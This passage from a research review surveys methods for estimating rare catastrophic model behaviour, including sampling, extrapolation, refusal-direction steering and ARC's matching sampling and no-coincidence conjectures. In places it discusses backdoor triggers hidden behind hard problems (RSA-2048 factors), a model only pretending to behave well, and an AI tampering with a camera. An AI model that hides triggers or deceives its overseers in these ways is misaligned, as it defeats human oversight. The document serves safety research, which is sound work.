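2. "Whiten" the recorded vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
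3. Choose one direction, and split each vector into a part $a$ along it and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, as if the two were independent.
5. Return the fraction of combinations that would make $t$ the top token.

Three inputs give nine combinations, three real and six synthetic. With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register events as rare as $10^{-9}$. The algorithm doesn't have to check each one, because for a fixed $b$, each condition "$t$ beats token $i$" is a linear inequality in $a$, and the values of $a$ that satisfy all of them form a single interval. After sorting the values of $a$, the algorithm can quickly count how many fall in that interval.

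The extra combinations help only if both parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton show this with two independent standard Gaussians, $a$ and $b$. If the event is that $a + b$ exceeds a high threshold, QLD needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples, or 32,000 for $p = 10^{-9}$. For $a + 2b$, it needs about $p^{-5/9}$, or 100,000. If only $a$ matters, it needs a billion, the same as Monte Carlo sampling. In the model, $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ the other 511, so the chosen direction has to be unusually important. QLD uses the direction of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output $t$, which is where the event would be most likely if the activations were Gaussian.

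### Uncorrelated parts that are not independent

Whitening removes the correlation between $a$ and $b$, but they can still depend on each other. Suppose each part is usually 0, but on one input in a thousand it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the event requires both to be $+1$. QLD would estimate

$$\left(\frac{1}{2000}\right)^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The covariance is zero both when the two parts are never active on the same input and when they are always active on the same inputs, with independent signs. The true probability is zero in the first case and $\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac14 = 2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the second, which is a thousand times the estimate.

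Dependence of some kind clearly limits QLD on the trained models. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples than the budget allowed, its performance improved but levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. An uneven split between $a$ and $b$ would matter less with more samples, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the task and found that QLD mostly errs by overestimating the probability of rare events. They point to activations with heavy tails and large outliers, which whitening doesn't remove.

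### Results

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Constant" is the best single guess for all the targets in a distribution. It stands in for Monte Carlo sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
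| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on every model, QLD beat GLD, and GLD was barely better than a constant. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model, and MHIS was best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. QLD's lead over the constant shrank with depth, from 0.80 to 0.46, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

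None of the methods was accurate. A method would score a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or if all were 3.8 times too low. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which rank the methods in the same order. On the four-layer model, these squared errors correspond to a typical error of a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant. The constant's error is this small only because every target lies within a known range of four orders of magnitude.

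Scores varied widely around the averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on texts of the form "A for American R for Return" but 2.30 on strings of capitalised words from Python code. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model on Spanish text.

QLD also has an advantage that the comparison doesn't measure. It uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, while the importance-sampling methods need new runs for each token, about 17 million or more in total, and also need gradients. Someone who wanted to monitor many possible outputs at once might prefer QLD even though each estimate is worse.

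Fitting the constants in the formula $ax^c + b$ requires knowing the true probabilities of other targets, which makes these results harder to apply in practice. Wu and Hilton guarded against overfitting by scoring each target with constants fitted to the others. But Parulekar and Liu object that these probabilities would generally be unavailable in deployment, and that without them the importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

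They also propose a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. If a score has to pass nine successive thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the overall probability is $10^{-9}$. The estimator starts from a distribution fitted to the model's final activations. At each threshold it discards the activations that fall short, copies those that pass, and moves the copies randomly within the region above the threshold. It doesn't need to find a text that produces these activations, but its estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better, because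 it tends to overestimate.

### Why not simply search?

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though it performed worse, because it could still work when nobody can find an input that produces the event, as with SHA-256. They also hope that methods unlike red teaming could lead to new ways to make rare failures less likely. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but the researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. The gap between searching and extrapolating may therefore be larger than the table shows.

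The task is also far from a realistic catastrophe. A developer worried about a single token could just block it, but the dangerous behaviours that Wu and Hilton have in mind involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, such as forming and carrying out a plan. Real inputs don't consist of independent tokens either. ITGIS depends on that independence and MHIS would need adapting without it, whereas GLD and QLD would work on any distribution that can be sampled. However, QLD requires the event to be a set of linear inequalities in the final activations, and "this plan would cause large-scale harm" is not such an event.

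### Forecasting the worst queries

Later work has mostly dealt with whole replies, which chatbots generate partly at random. Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then ask what the highest elicitation probability will be among many more queries than anyone has tested.

The method assumes that the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many queries have reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. At that rate, it would be 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima,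 gives some support for this approach. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution here.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the tail is modeled. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to all the scores, instead of fitting a line to the top ten as the Gumbel method does. They used both methods to forecast how often a query would exceed a high elicitation probability when few or no test queries did. The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, and the Gaussian ones by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. More test data made the Gaussian forecasts worse, because it improved the fit to typical queries but not to the tail.

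For the worst query, the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute, as a substitute for the probability of any harmful reply. The method also assumes future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

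### Sampling rare replies

Other methods fix the query and estimate the probability of a rare reply. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics to search for stories with an extreme reading age from an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The algorithm cuts a story at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. In a search for high reading ages, it always keeps a rewrite that raises the reading age and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. Chains of rewrites that favor extreme reading ages more or less strongly cover different parts of the tail, and reweighting combines them into one distribution.

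The resulting tails were far from Gaussian. The highest scores came from stories in which the model got stuck repeating "ru" dozens of times in one very long word. The model gave these stories high probabilities, although nothing like them appeared in its training data. A curve fitted to the scores of ordinary stories would predict these extreme scores poorly, because they come from a different behaviour.

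The method needs a graded score to guide it towards the event, and Dorman and colleagues say it won't work directly on a yes-or-no property such as "unsafe". Some of their tail estimates changed considerably when they doubled the length of the chains, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own set of events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$.

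Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction". Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. They sample replies from this altered model and reweight each one by its probability under the original.

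The weight of a reply is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models compound over long replies. If their probabilities differ by 5% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token reply differs from 1 by a factor of about 130. A few replies can then dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mixed the two models, or used the unsafe model only for the opening and the original for the rest. They tuned these choices on a tenth of the requests. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below $10^{-4}$.

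Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model instead of steering it. Training needs no examples of the rare event, but it does need a smooth signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to producing one. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 128 samples from the trained copy were enough to estimate probabilities below $10^{-7}$, with 95% of the estimates typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the event.

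### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use an unsafe variant, but they replace reweighting with extrapolation. They took Qwen 3 4B, an open model, and a version of it without the refusal direction, and blended their logits at every token:

$$\alpha \times \text{original} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{unsafe}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the unsafe model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. In tests of intermediate blends, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increased, once the rate was well below 1. If a blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model.

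Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well each method could separate those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. This is weaker than a test of accuracy, because a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would do as well as a perfect one. Their method did better than importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples straight from the unsafe model, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

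| Method | What is random | Reported saving | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The query, and the reply to each query | Forecasts for up to 1,000 times more queries than tested | Gumbel shape, already visible in the ten worst test queries |
| Dorman and colleagues | The reply | Densities orders of magnitude lower for the same number of tokens | No fixed shape, but a graded score must lead to the event |
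| Angell and colleagues | The reply | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | No fixed shape, but the unsafe model must fail in the same ways as the original |
| Yang and colleagues | The reply | Over 800 times for events rarer than $10^{-7}$, including training | No fixed shape, but the trained copy must cover all the likely ways to fail |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The reply | Up to 30 times fewer samples | The log of the rate is linear along the path |

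The savings come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. An estimator that works from the weights alone should still be judged against these methods, because anyone considering it could use them instead. But the methods have been tested mainly where sampling can succeed. Wu and Hilton's targets all appeared in 4.3 billion random runs, and Angell and colleagues judged their method by failures that appeared within 10,000 replies. Neither test includes failures that no search can reach, which are the ones that estimates from the weights are meant for.

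## Whether every regularity in a network can be explained to an estimator

When no search can find a failure, the only evidence of it is in the weights. An estimator that assumes independence will miss that evidence unless it receives an explanation of the structure involved. The Alignment Research Center is betting that a short explanation always exists, and in November 2025 it stated this bet in its most precise form so far, the matching sampling principle.

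### The matching sampling principle

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, with the catastrophe detector attached. It takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and the task is to estimate its average output over $x$ for a given $c$. According to the principle:

- for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G_M$ such that,
- for every set of weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that,
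- for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimate $G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ is mechanistic, takes time $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, and satisfies

$$E_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; \varepsilon^2\, E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Both limits match what Monte Carlo sampling achieves with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, or 10,000 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The order of the clauses means that one estimator has to work for every network of a given design, and only the explanation may depend on the weights.

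Without the context $c$, the principle would be trivial, because the explanation $\pi$ could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. But if $c$ is 100 bits long, there are $2^{100}$ averages, one for each context, and a short $\pi$ cannot list them all. The estimator only has to do well on average over random contexts, because $c$ might encode a program, and no explanation written in advance could cover the hardest possible program.

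The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so the principle isn't yet a mathematical conjecture. The results on random half-spaces and random MLPs also support it less than they might seem to. In those problems $\theta$ is empty and the random directions or weights serve as $c$. There is no special structure to explain, so $\pi$ is empty too. The results therefore show only that an estimator can do as well as sampling when it needs no explanation.

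The principle is so general that the architecture could be a universal computer that runs $\theta$ as its program for at most a million steps. A single estimator would then have to handle every program, given a suitable explanation. Solving that case would solve all the others, since any network can be rewritten as a program.

For rare events, though, the principle guarantees as little as the theorems about random MLPs do, because a guess of zero meets the error limit whenever $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs would produce less than one catastrophe on average. ARC also hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all weights will do far better than sampling on highly structured weights, such as those of trained networks. The principle doesn't imply this, but tail estimation depends on it.

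### A circuit that outputs 1 too rarely

ARC's argument for the principle begins with a circuit that takes 100 random bits and outputs a single bit. A simple gate-by-gate estimate gives a 50% chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 49%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. The puzzle is how an estimator could detect it without sampling.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, so something about the circuit must explain it. If the output on each of the $2^{100}$ inputs were a separate coin flip, the overall rate would typically differ from one half by about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, and a gap of 0.01 is about 20 trillion times larger.

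Different gates may reuse the same inputs, as in the small circuit from earlier whose true probability was $1/8$ instead of $1/16$. Then $\pi$ can identify the reuse, and the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit. Or perhaps only ten of the 100 bits affect the output. That leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% is an ordinary result for 1,024 coin flips, with no deeper explanation. Then $\pi$ can list the ten bits that matter, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases and count.

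With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and count the others as one half each. If the unchecked outputs behave like coin flips, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{512 \times \tfrac14}{1024^2} \approx 0.00012,$$

compared with $\tfrac14/512 \approx 0.00049$ for sampling. That is only four times better, and it's the reason why ARC aims to match sampling in general and not to beat it by a wide margin.

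The argument works for both versions of this circuit. ARC extends it to all circuits by reasoning that if an estimator still does worse than sampling after reading $\pi$, $\pi$ must have left out some structure. But if "structure" means whatever makes the estimate wrong, this is true by definition. The real claim is that $\pi$ can always be short and that the estimator can always use it quickly, and the 49% example doesn't test either part.

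### Explaining a network while it trains

An explanation is useless in practice if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm $T$, which turns a random seed $s$ into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$, which turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error limit applies on average over seeds as well as contexts. The original principle is the special case in which $T$ and $E$ have unlimited computing power.

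The seed includes the random starting weights and the random choices of training data, so $E$ can follow everything $T$ does and build the explanation step by step. If this took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

ARC is content for the estimator to accept $\pi$ without checking that it is true. Suppose $T$ tries a huge number of random functions and keeps the one with the highest average output. Nothing in the chosen function explains why its average is high. $E$ has access to the selection, so it can state in $\pi$ that the function is an unusually lucky draw, but it can't include a short proof. The luckiest of $2^{|\theta|}$ random functions has a squared deviation roughly $|\theta|$ times the typical one, so if ARC required a proof, it would have to give the estimator roughly $|\theta|$ times as long,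 which is about a trillion times as long for a network with a trillion parameters.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this rests on a belief, stated by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The reason needn't be a proof. For example, up to a given number, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, although the proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

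Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turned the belief into a statement that could be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

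- for every $C$ with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such $\pi$.

To see why $P$ would be an outrageous coincidence, take $n = 20$. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so there should be about a million hits. The chance of none at all is

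$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n} \approx 10^{-455{,}000}.$$

There are fewer than $10^{10{,}500}$ ways to build a 60-layer circuit of the kind Neyman describes, far too few for one of them to have property $P$ by luck. Yet some of these circuits do have it, and for one of them the explanation is obvious. It flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

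The conjecture does not require $V$ to confirm that $P$ is true. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. There are now only $2^n$ separate chances for a hit, and the probability of no hits is about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept every circuit of this type that has property $P$, and it can't easily distinguish those from the rest, so it may have to accept every circuit of this type. The conjecture allows this because hardly any random circuits are of this type.

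Without that leeway, the conjecture would be much less plausible. If 99% became 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes it harder to regard the 99% version as a weak claim.

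The counting argument shows that a circuit with property $P$ almost certainly isn't an accident, but it doesn't show that the property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm could recognise if given it. ARC has proved a similar principle for graphs with far too many triangles, and two other researchers extended it to polygons and permanents, but ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be informative. Neyman acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. ARC suspects that even if it's true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every conceivable accident.

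A proof of the conjecture would still leave much of ARC's programme unsupported, because $V$ outputs a yes or no rather than a probability, and the conjecture does not imply that anyone can find $\pi$. Neyman says a disproof might lead ARC to stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and to change research direction.

### Wide random networks as a baseline

A conjecture about coincidences needs a setting in which typical behaviour looks random. ARC's first attempt considered ordinary circuits that always output 1. It failed because many kinds of deep random circuit nearly always output a constant, so this property is unsurprising and needs no special explanation.

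Random neural networks can have the same flaw, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when. They fix a set of inputs, draw the weights at random, and ask how strongly the network's outputs on two different inputs are correlated. If the correlation at one layer is $k$, then at the next it is

$$\frac{E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]}{E[\phi(u)^2]},$$

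where $\phi$ is the activation function and $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $k$. For ReLU, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and with more layers it approaches 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output on every input. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU, so that its average is zero, changes this completely. Zero correlation now stays at zero, and a small correlation shrinks by about 27% per layer.

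Outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU and GELU must be shifted to average zero. The derivation of this result ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a new setting for the conjecture. The coincidence would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. With $n$ independent outputs, each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of doing so, so it would be very surprising if none did in a set much larger than $2^n$. They don't offer an algorithm to serve as $V$, and the result isn't evidence that the conjecture is true. They write that if the conjecture is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common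 and that we should expect some inside AI models.

### Hard problems inside the network

The best-known objection is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard. This rules out an estimator that is accurate on every possible tail risk, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. If a 3-CNF formula with 100 variables has either one satisfying assignment or none, a random assignment satisfies it with probability $2^{-100}$ or 0. Sampling can't tell these cases apart, so an estimator can match sampling without telling them apart either.

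A model could also use a hard problem as its trigger, like the cryptographic puzzle mentioned earlier. Suppose it behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication, so the model would detect the trigger immediately. But a random 1,024-bit number has only about a $10^{-308}$ chance of being one of the factors, so the model would still look safe even if an estimator computed this probability correctly.

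The Alignment Research Center thinks the answer is to allow input distributions that nobody can sample from. "The correct factors of RSA-2048, in either order" is a well-defined distribution, even though nobody can write down an example from it. An estimator working from the weights might follow what the network does after the multiplication succeeds, without seeing the factors. However, someone would first have to think of including factorisations in the distribution, and nobody has built an estimator that does this for a trained model.

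The structure might also be present in the weights but impossible to extract. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Roughly speaking, this means scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what it does on particular inputs. ARC accepts that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

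Obfuscation doesn't refute the claim that explanations exist, though. Whoever scrambled the program could supply the original and the random seed as a short explanation, and anyone could then repeat the scrambling and confirm that it gives the same code. But only someone who had seen the program being made could write that explanation.

### Keeping pace with the training process

This is essentially the Alignment Research Center's reply to all the hardness results. It imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a 3-CNF formula $F$. If someone drew $F$ at random, with $m$ clauses, then the probability that a random input satisfies the formula, averaged over all the formulas they might have drawn, is exactly $(7/8)^m$. That is a reasonable estimate for $F$ even though nobody can efficiently compute the true value.

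If training selected $F$ because it has solutions, that estimate could be far too low. With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the estimate is $(7/8)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-58}$. But if the process that made $F$ first chose an assignment and then wrote only clauses that this assignment satisfies, the true probability is at least $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which is more than $10^{27}$ times the estimate. Someone who watched the process knows the hidden assignment, but someone who sees only the finished formula may struggle to find it, at least in larger and more carefully constructed cases.

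ARC concludes that the estimator never has to solve an arbitrary hard problem. It needs only the information that went into selecting the weights, and training is an "existence proof" that a process with as much compute as training used can make use of this information. The estimator would start by treating the network as random and update its estimate at each training step. It also wouldn't have to predict every accident, because ARC is mainly concerned with deliberate catastrophes, and a model that plans one must contain machinery for planning, which training built.

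This is a good answer to the claim that hardness results make the project impossible, but a weaker reason to expect success. In the formula example, the crucial fact can be read directly from the process, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves no record of why its adjustments to the weights help. A complete log of training does determine the final network, but turning that log into an explanation takes further computation, and nobody has shown that it takes only a constant factor more than training. The reply also assumes access to the training run, so it doesn't help with a model downloaded from elsewhere or one whose weights somebody has tampered with.

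### What counts as explained

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. ARC supported Matolcsi in writing up the reasons and recommended the resulting posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though possible, and points out that a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. But Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network.

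GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The cause lies in American political history, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. Any explanation has to accept some facts like this, which Matolcsi calls empirical regularities, but accepting too many is dangerous. If an explanation also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it can't reveal that the model is only pretending.

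ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations by how well they covered the important facts, and to use the scores to direct an automatic search with limited compute. Matolcsi doubted that any score could direct the search properly. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned, before reaching the part of the network that deceives people. ARC's usual answer was that the explanation need only contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

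Some explanations also have to mention goals. We expect a shop to have food, without knowing the details, because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains an image of the diamond equally well whether the AI is guarding the diamond or has tampered with the camera.

One ARC researcher at first suggested setting empirical regularities aside until the mathematics was further along, then conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them. In the discussion under the post in 2026, ARC took a bolder position that no longer allows any brute facts about computation. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, the estimator should derive that figure from the program, its opponent and the rules, more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of computation.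 Only facts about the outside world may go unexplained, and they should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method designed to favor simple facts shouldn't adopt it.

ARC also says it no longer needs to decide which details deserve an explanation. One $\pi$, about as long as the network's list of weights, should capture everything the network has learned, and the estimator computes the endless unstructured details as precisely as the available compute allows. This removes the problem of the apples and the Moon, but it requires far more of the explanation. ARC admits that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the agenda's earlier steps. The advantage is that a failure would be harder to excuse, because ARC could no longer dismiss an unexplained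 computation as an empirical regularity.

### The agenda in 2026

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described the current plan in a 2026 personal overview. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as it appears and convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. They would combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate.

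The estimators for random networks are the most advanced part of the work. Winer would allow ordinary sampling to learn what people ask a chatbot. Winer argues that training has optimised the model to look good, perhaps deceptively, while nobody has optimised the world that way, leaving aside deliberately poisoned data. ARC has spent little time on real-world inputs or on deciding what behaviour to aim for. An optional component would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how it would work.

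The largest gap is in detecting and describing structure. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network, but Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer adds that good examples on simple models would be a "huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to ARC that year as executive director, separates the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano gives less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand what they discovered by hand, which is some encouragement, but it is an open question whether the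 same holds for behaviour that gradient descent discovers. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano also describes a conjecture stronger than matching, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. The counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found to a similar conjecture counts against this one. More immediately, ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, such as the tiny models in AlgZoo, to its own standard.

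## Trained networks and the structure an estimator must be given

The White-Box Estimation Challenge used only random networks, although AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal. Every network has random weights when training begins, so the existing estimators cover the starting point. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a way to keep the estimate accurate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder, and it has several ideas but no working method.

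### What training changes

Cumulant propagation can leave out high-order cumulants because random weights keep them small in wide networks. But training favours whatever weights improve the output, and these may make the output depend heavily on just a few units.

Suppose a layer has 256 units that compute the squares of independent standard Gaussians, and the output is a weighted sum of these squares. The weights all have the same size, half of them are negative, and the output has variance 1. Its mean and third cumulant are 0, and its fourth cumulant is only $12/256$, or about 0.05. The probability that the output exceeds 6 is about $6 \times 10^{-9}$, but an estimate from the first three cumulants gives $10^{-9}$.

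Now suppose training moves all the weight onto two units, which compute $(x_1+x_2)^2/2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$. With weights of $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, the output is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} - \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2} = x_1x_2,$$

so the network has learned to multiply two of its inputs. The mean, variance and third cumulant haven't changed, and the estimate is still $10^{-9}$. But the fourth cumulant is now 6, and the true probability is $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$, about 370,000 times the estimate.

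Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. The obvious check is to compare the estimates for $K = 2$ and $K = 3$, but here they agree exactly. The theorems about random networks don't help either, because they bound the average error over random weights, and training selected these weights. A few thousand runs would expose this error, but not if the multiplication mattered only after a rare trigger.

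Tracking one more order would fix the example. But training could build a relationship among ten units that does not appear in any smaller group of them, and a layer of width 256 has about $4 \times 10^{17}$ distinct tenth-order cumulants. An estimator cannot track them all, so it needs some description of what training has built. Wu and colleagues think finding this description will probably require access to the training run or, if an adversary chose the weights, to the process that chose them.

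### A list of cumulants to track

The most direct remedy is to give the estimator a list of the extra cumulants that matter. The 2022 version of cumulant propagation already accepted such a list as its argument $\pi$. For the network that multiplies, the list would need only the fourth-order cumulants of the two units the network uses, and the estimator could calculate their values itself.

The list has to be selective. A weight matrix of width 256 has 65,536 entries, and the matching sampling principle allows $\pi$ to be about as long as the weights. Identifying a fourth-order cumulant requires naming four units, which takes about as much storage as one weight. $\pi$ therefore has room for only about one in 2,800 of the layer's 183 million fourth-order cumulants.

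ARC suspects that an algorithm could update the list at every gradient step, meaning each adjustment that training makes to the weights. This is plausible because one step changes a network only slightly, so most of the cumulants that mattered before should still matter. The difficulty is detecting when a new one starts to matter without calculating all 183 million, and ARC hasn't published a rule for doing this. A partial list also brings back the problem of impossible answers, such as negative probabilities.

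### Features that are assumed to be independent

Another proposal changes the variables instead of adding more statistics. Interpretability researchers often describe a layer with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of feature vectors and represents each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. They usually train it on sampled activations, one layer at a time. If catastrophic inputs are too rare to appear in the samples, the autoencoder may not learn the features that matter for catastrophes.

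The Alignment Research Center designed a version that doesn't need samples. It describes a layer by feature vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ and, for each one, a distribution over how strongly it is active. To generate activations from this description, one draws a strength $a_j$ for every feature independently and adds up $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The algorithm starts from the description of one layer, works out what the network does to it, and searches for the features that best describe the next layer. It measures the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

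$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = E_{x \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution that the network produces and $Q$ is the new description. ARC showed how to calculate a bound on this quantity with formulas, so in principle the result can depend on events that no sample would ever include.

Assuming that features are independent is less restrictive than it sounds, because an extra feature can represent a correlation. In the earlier example of 20 features with a common cause, a description could include the common cause as a 21st feature, equal to the sum of the other 20 and active on one input in a million.

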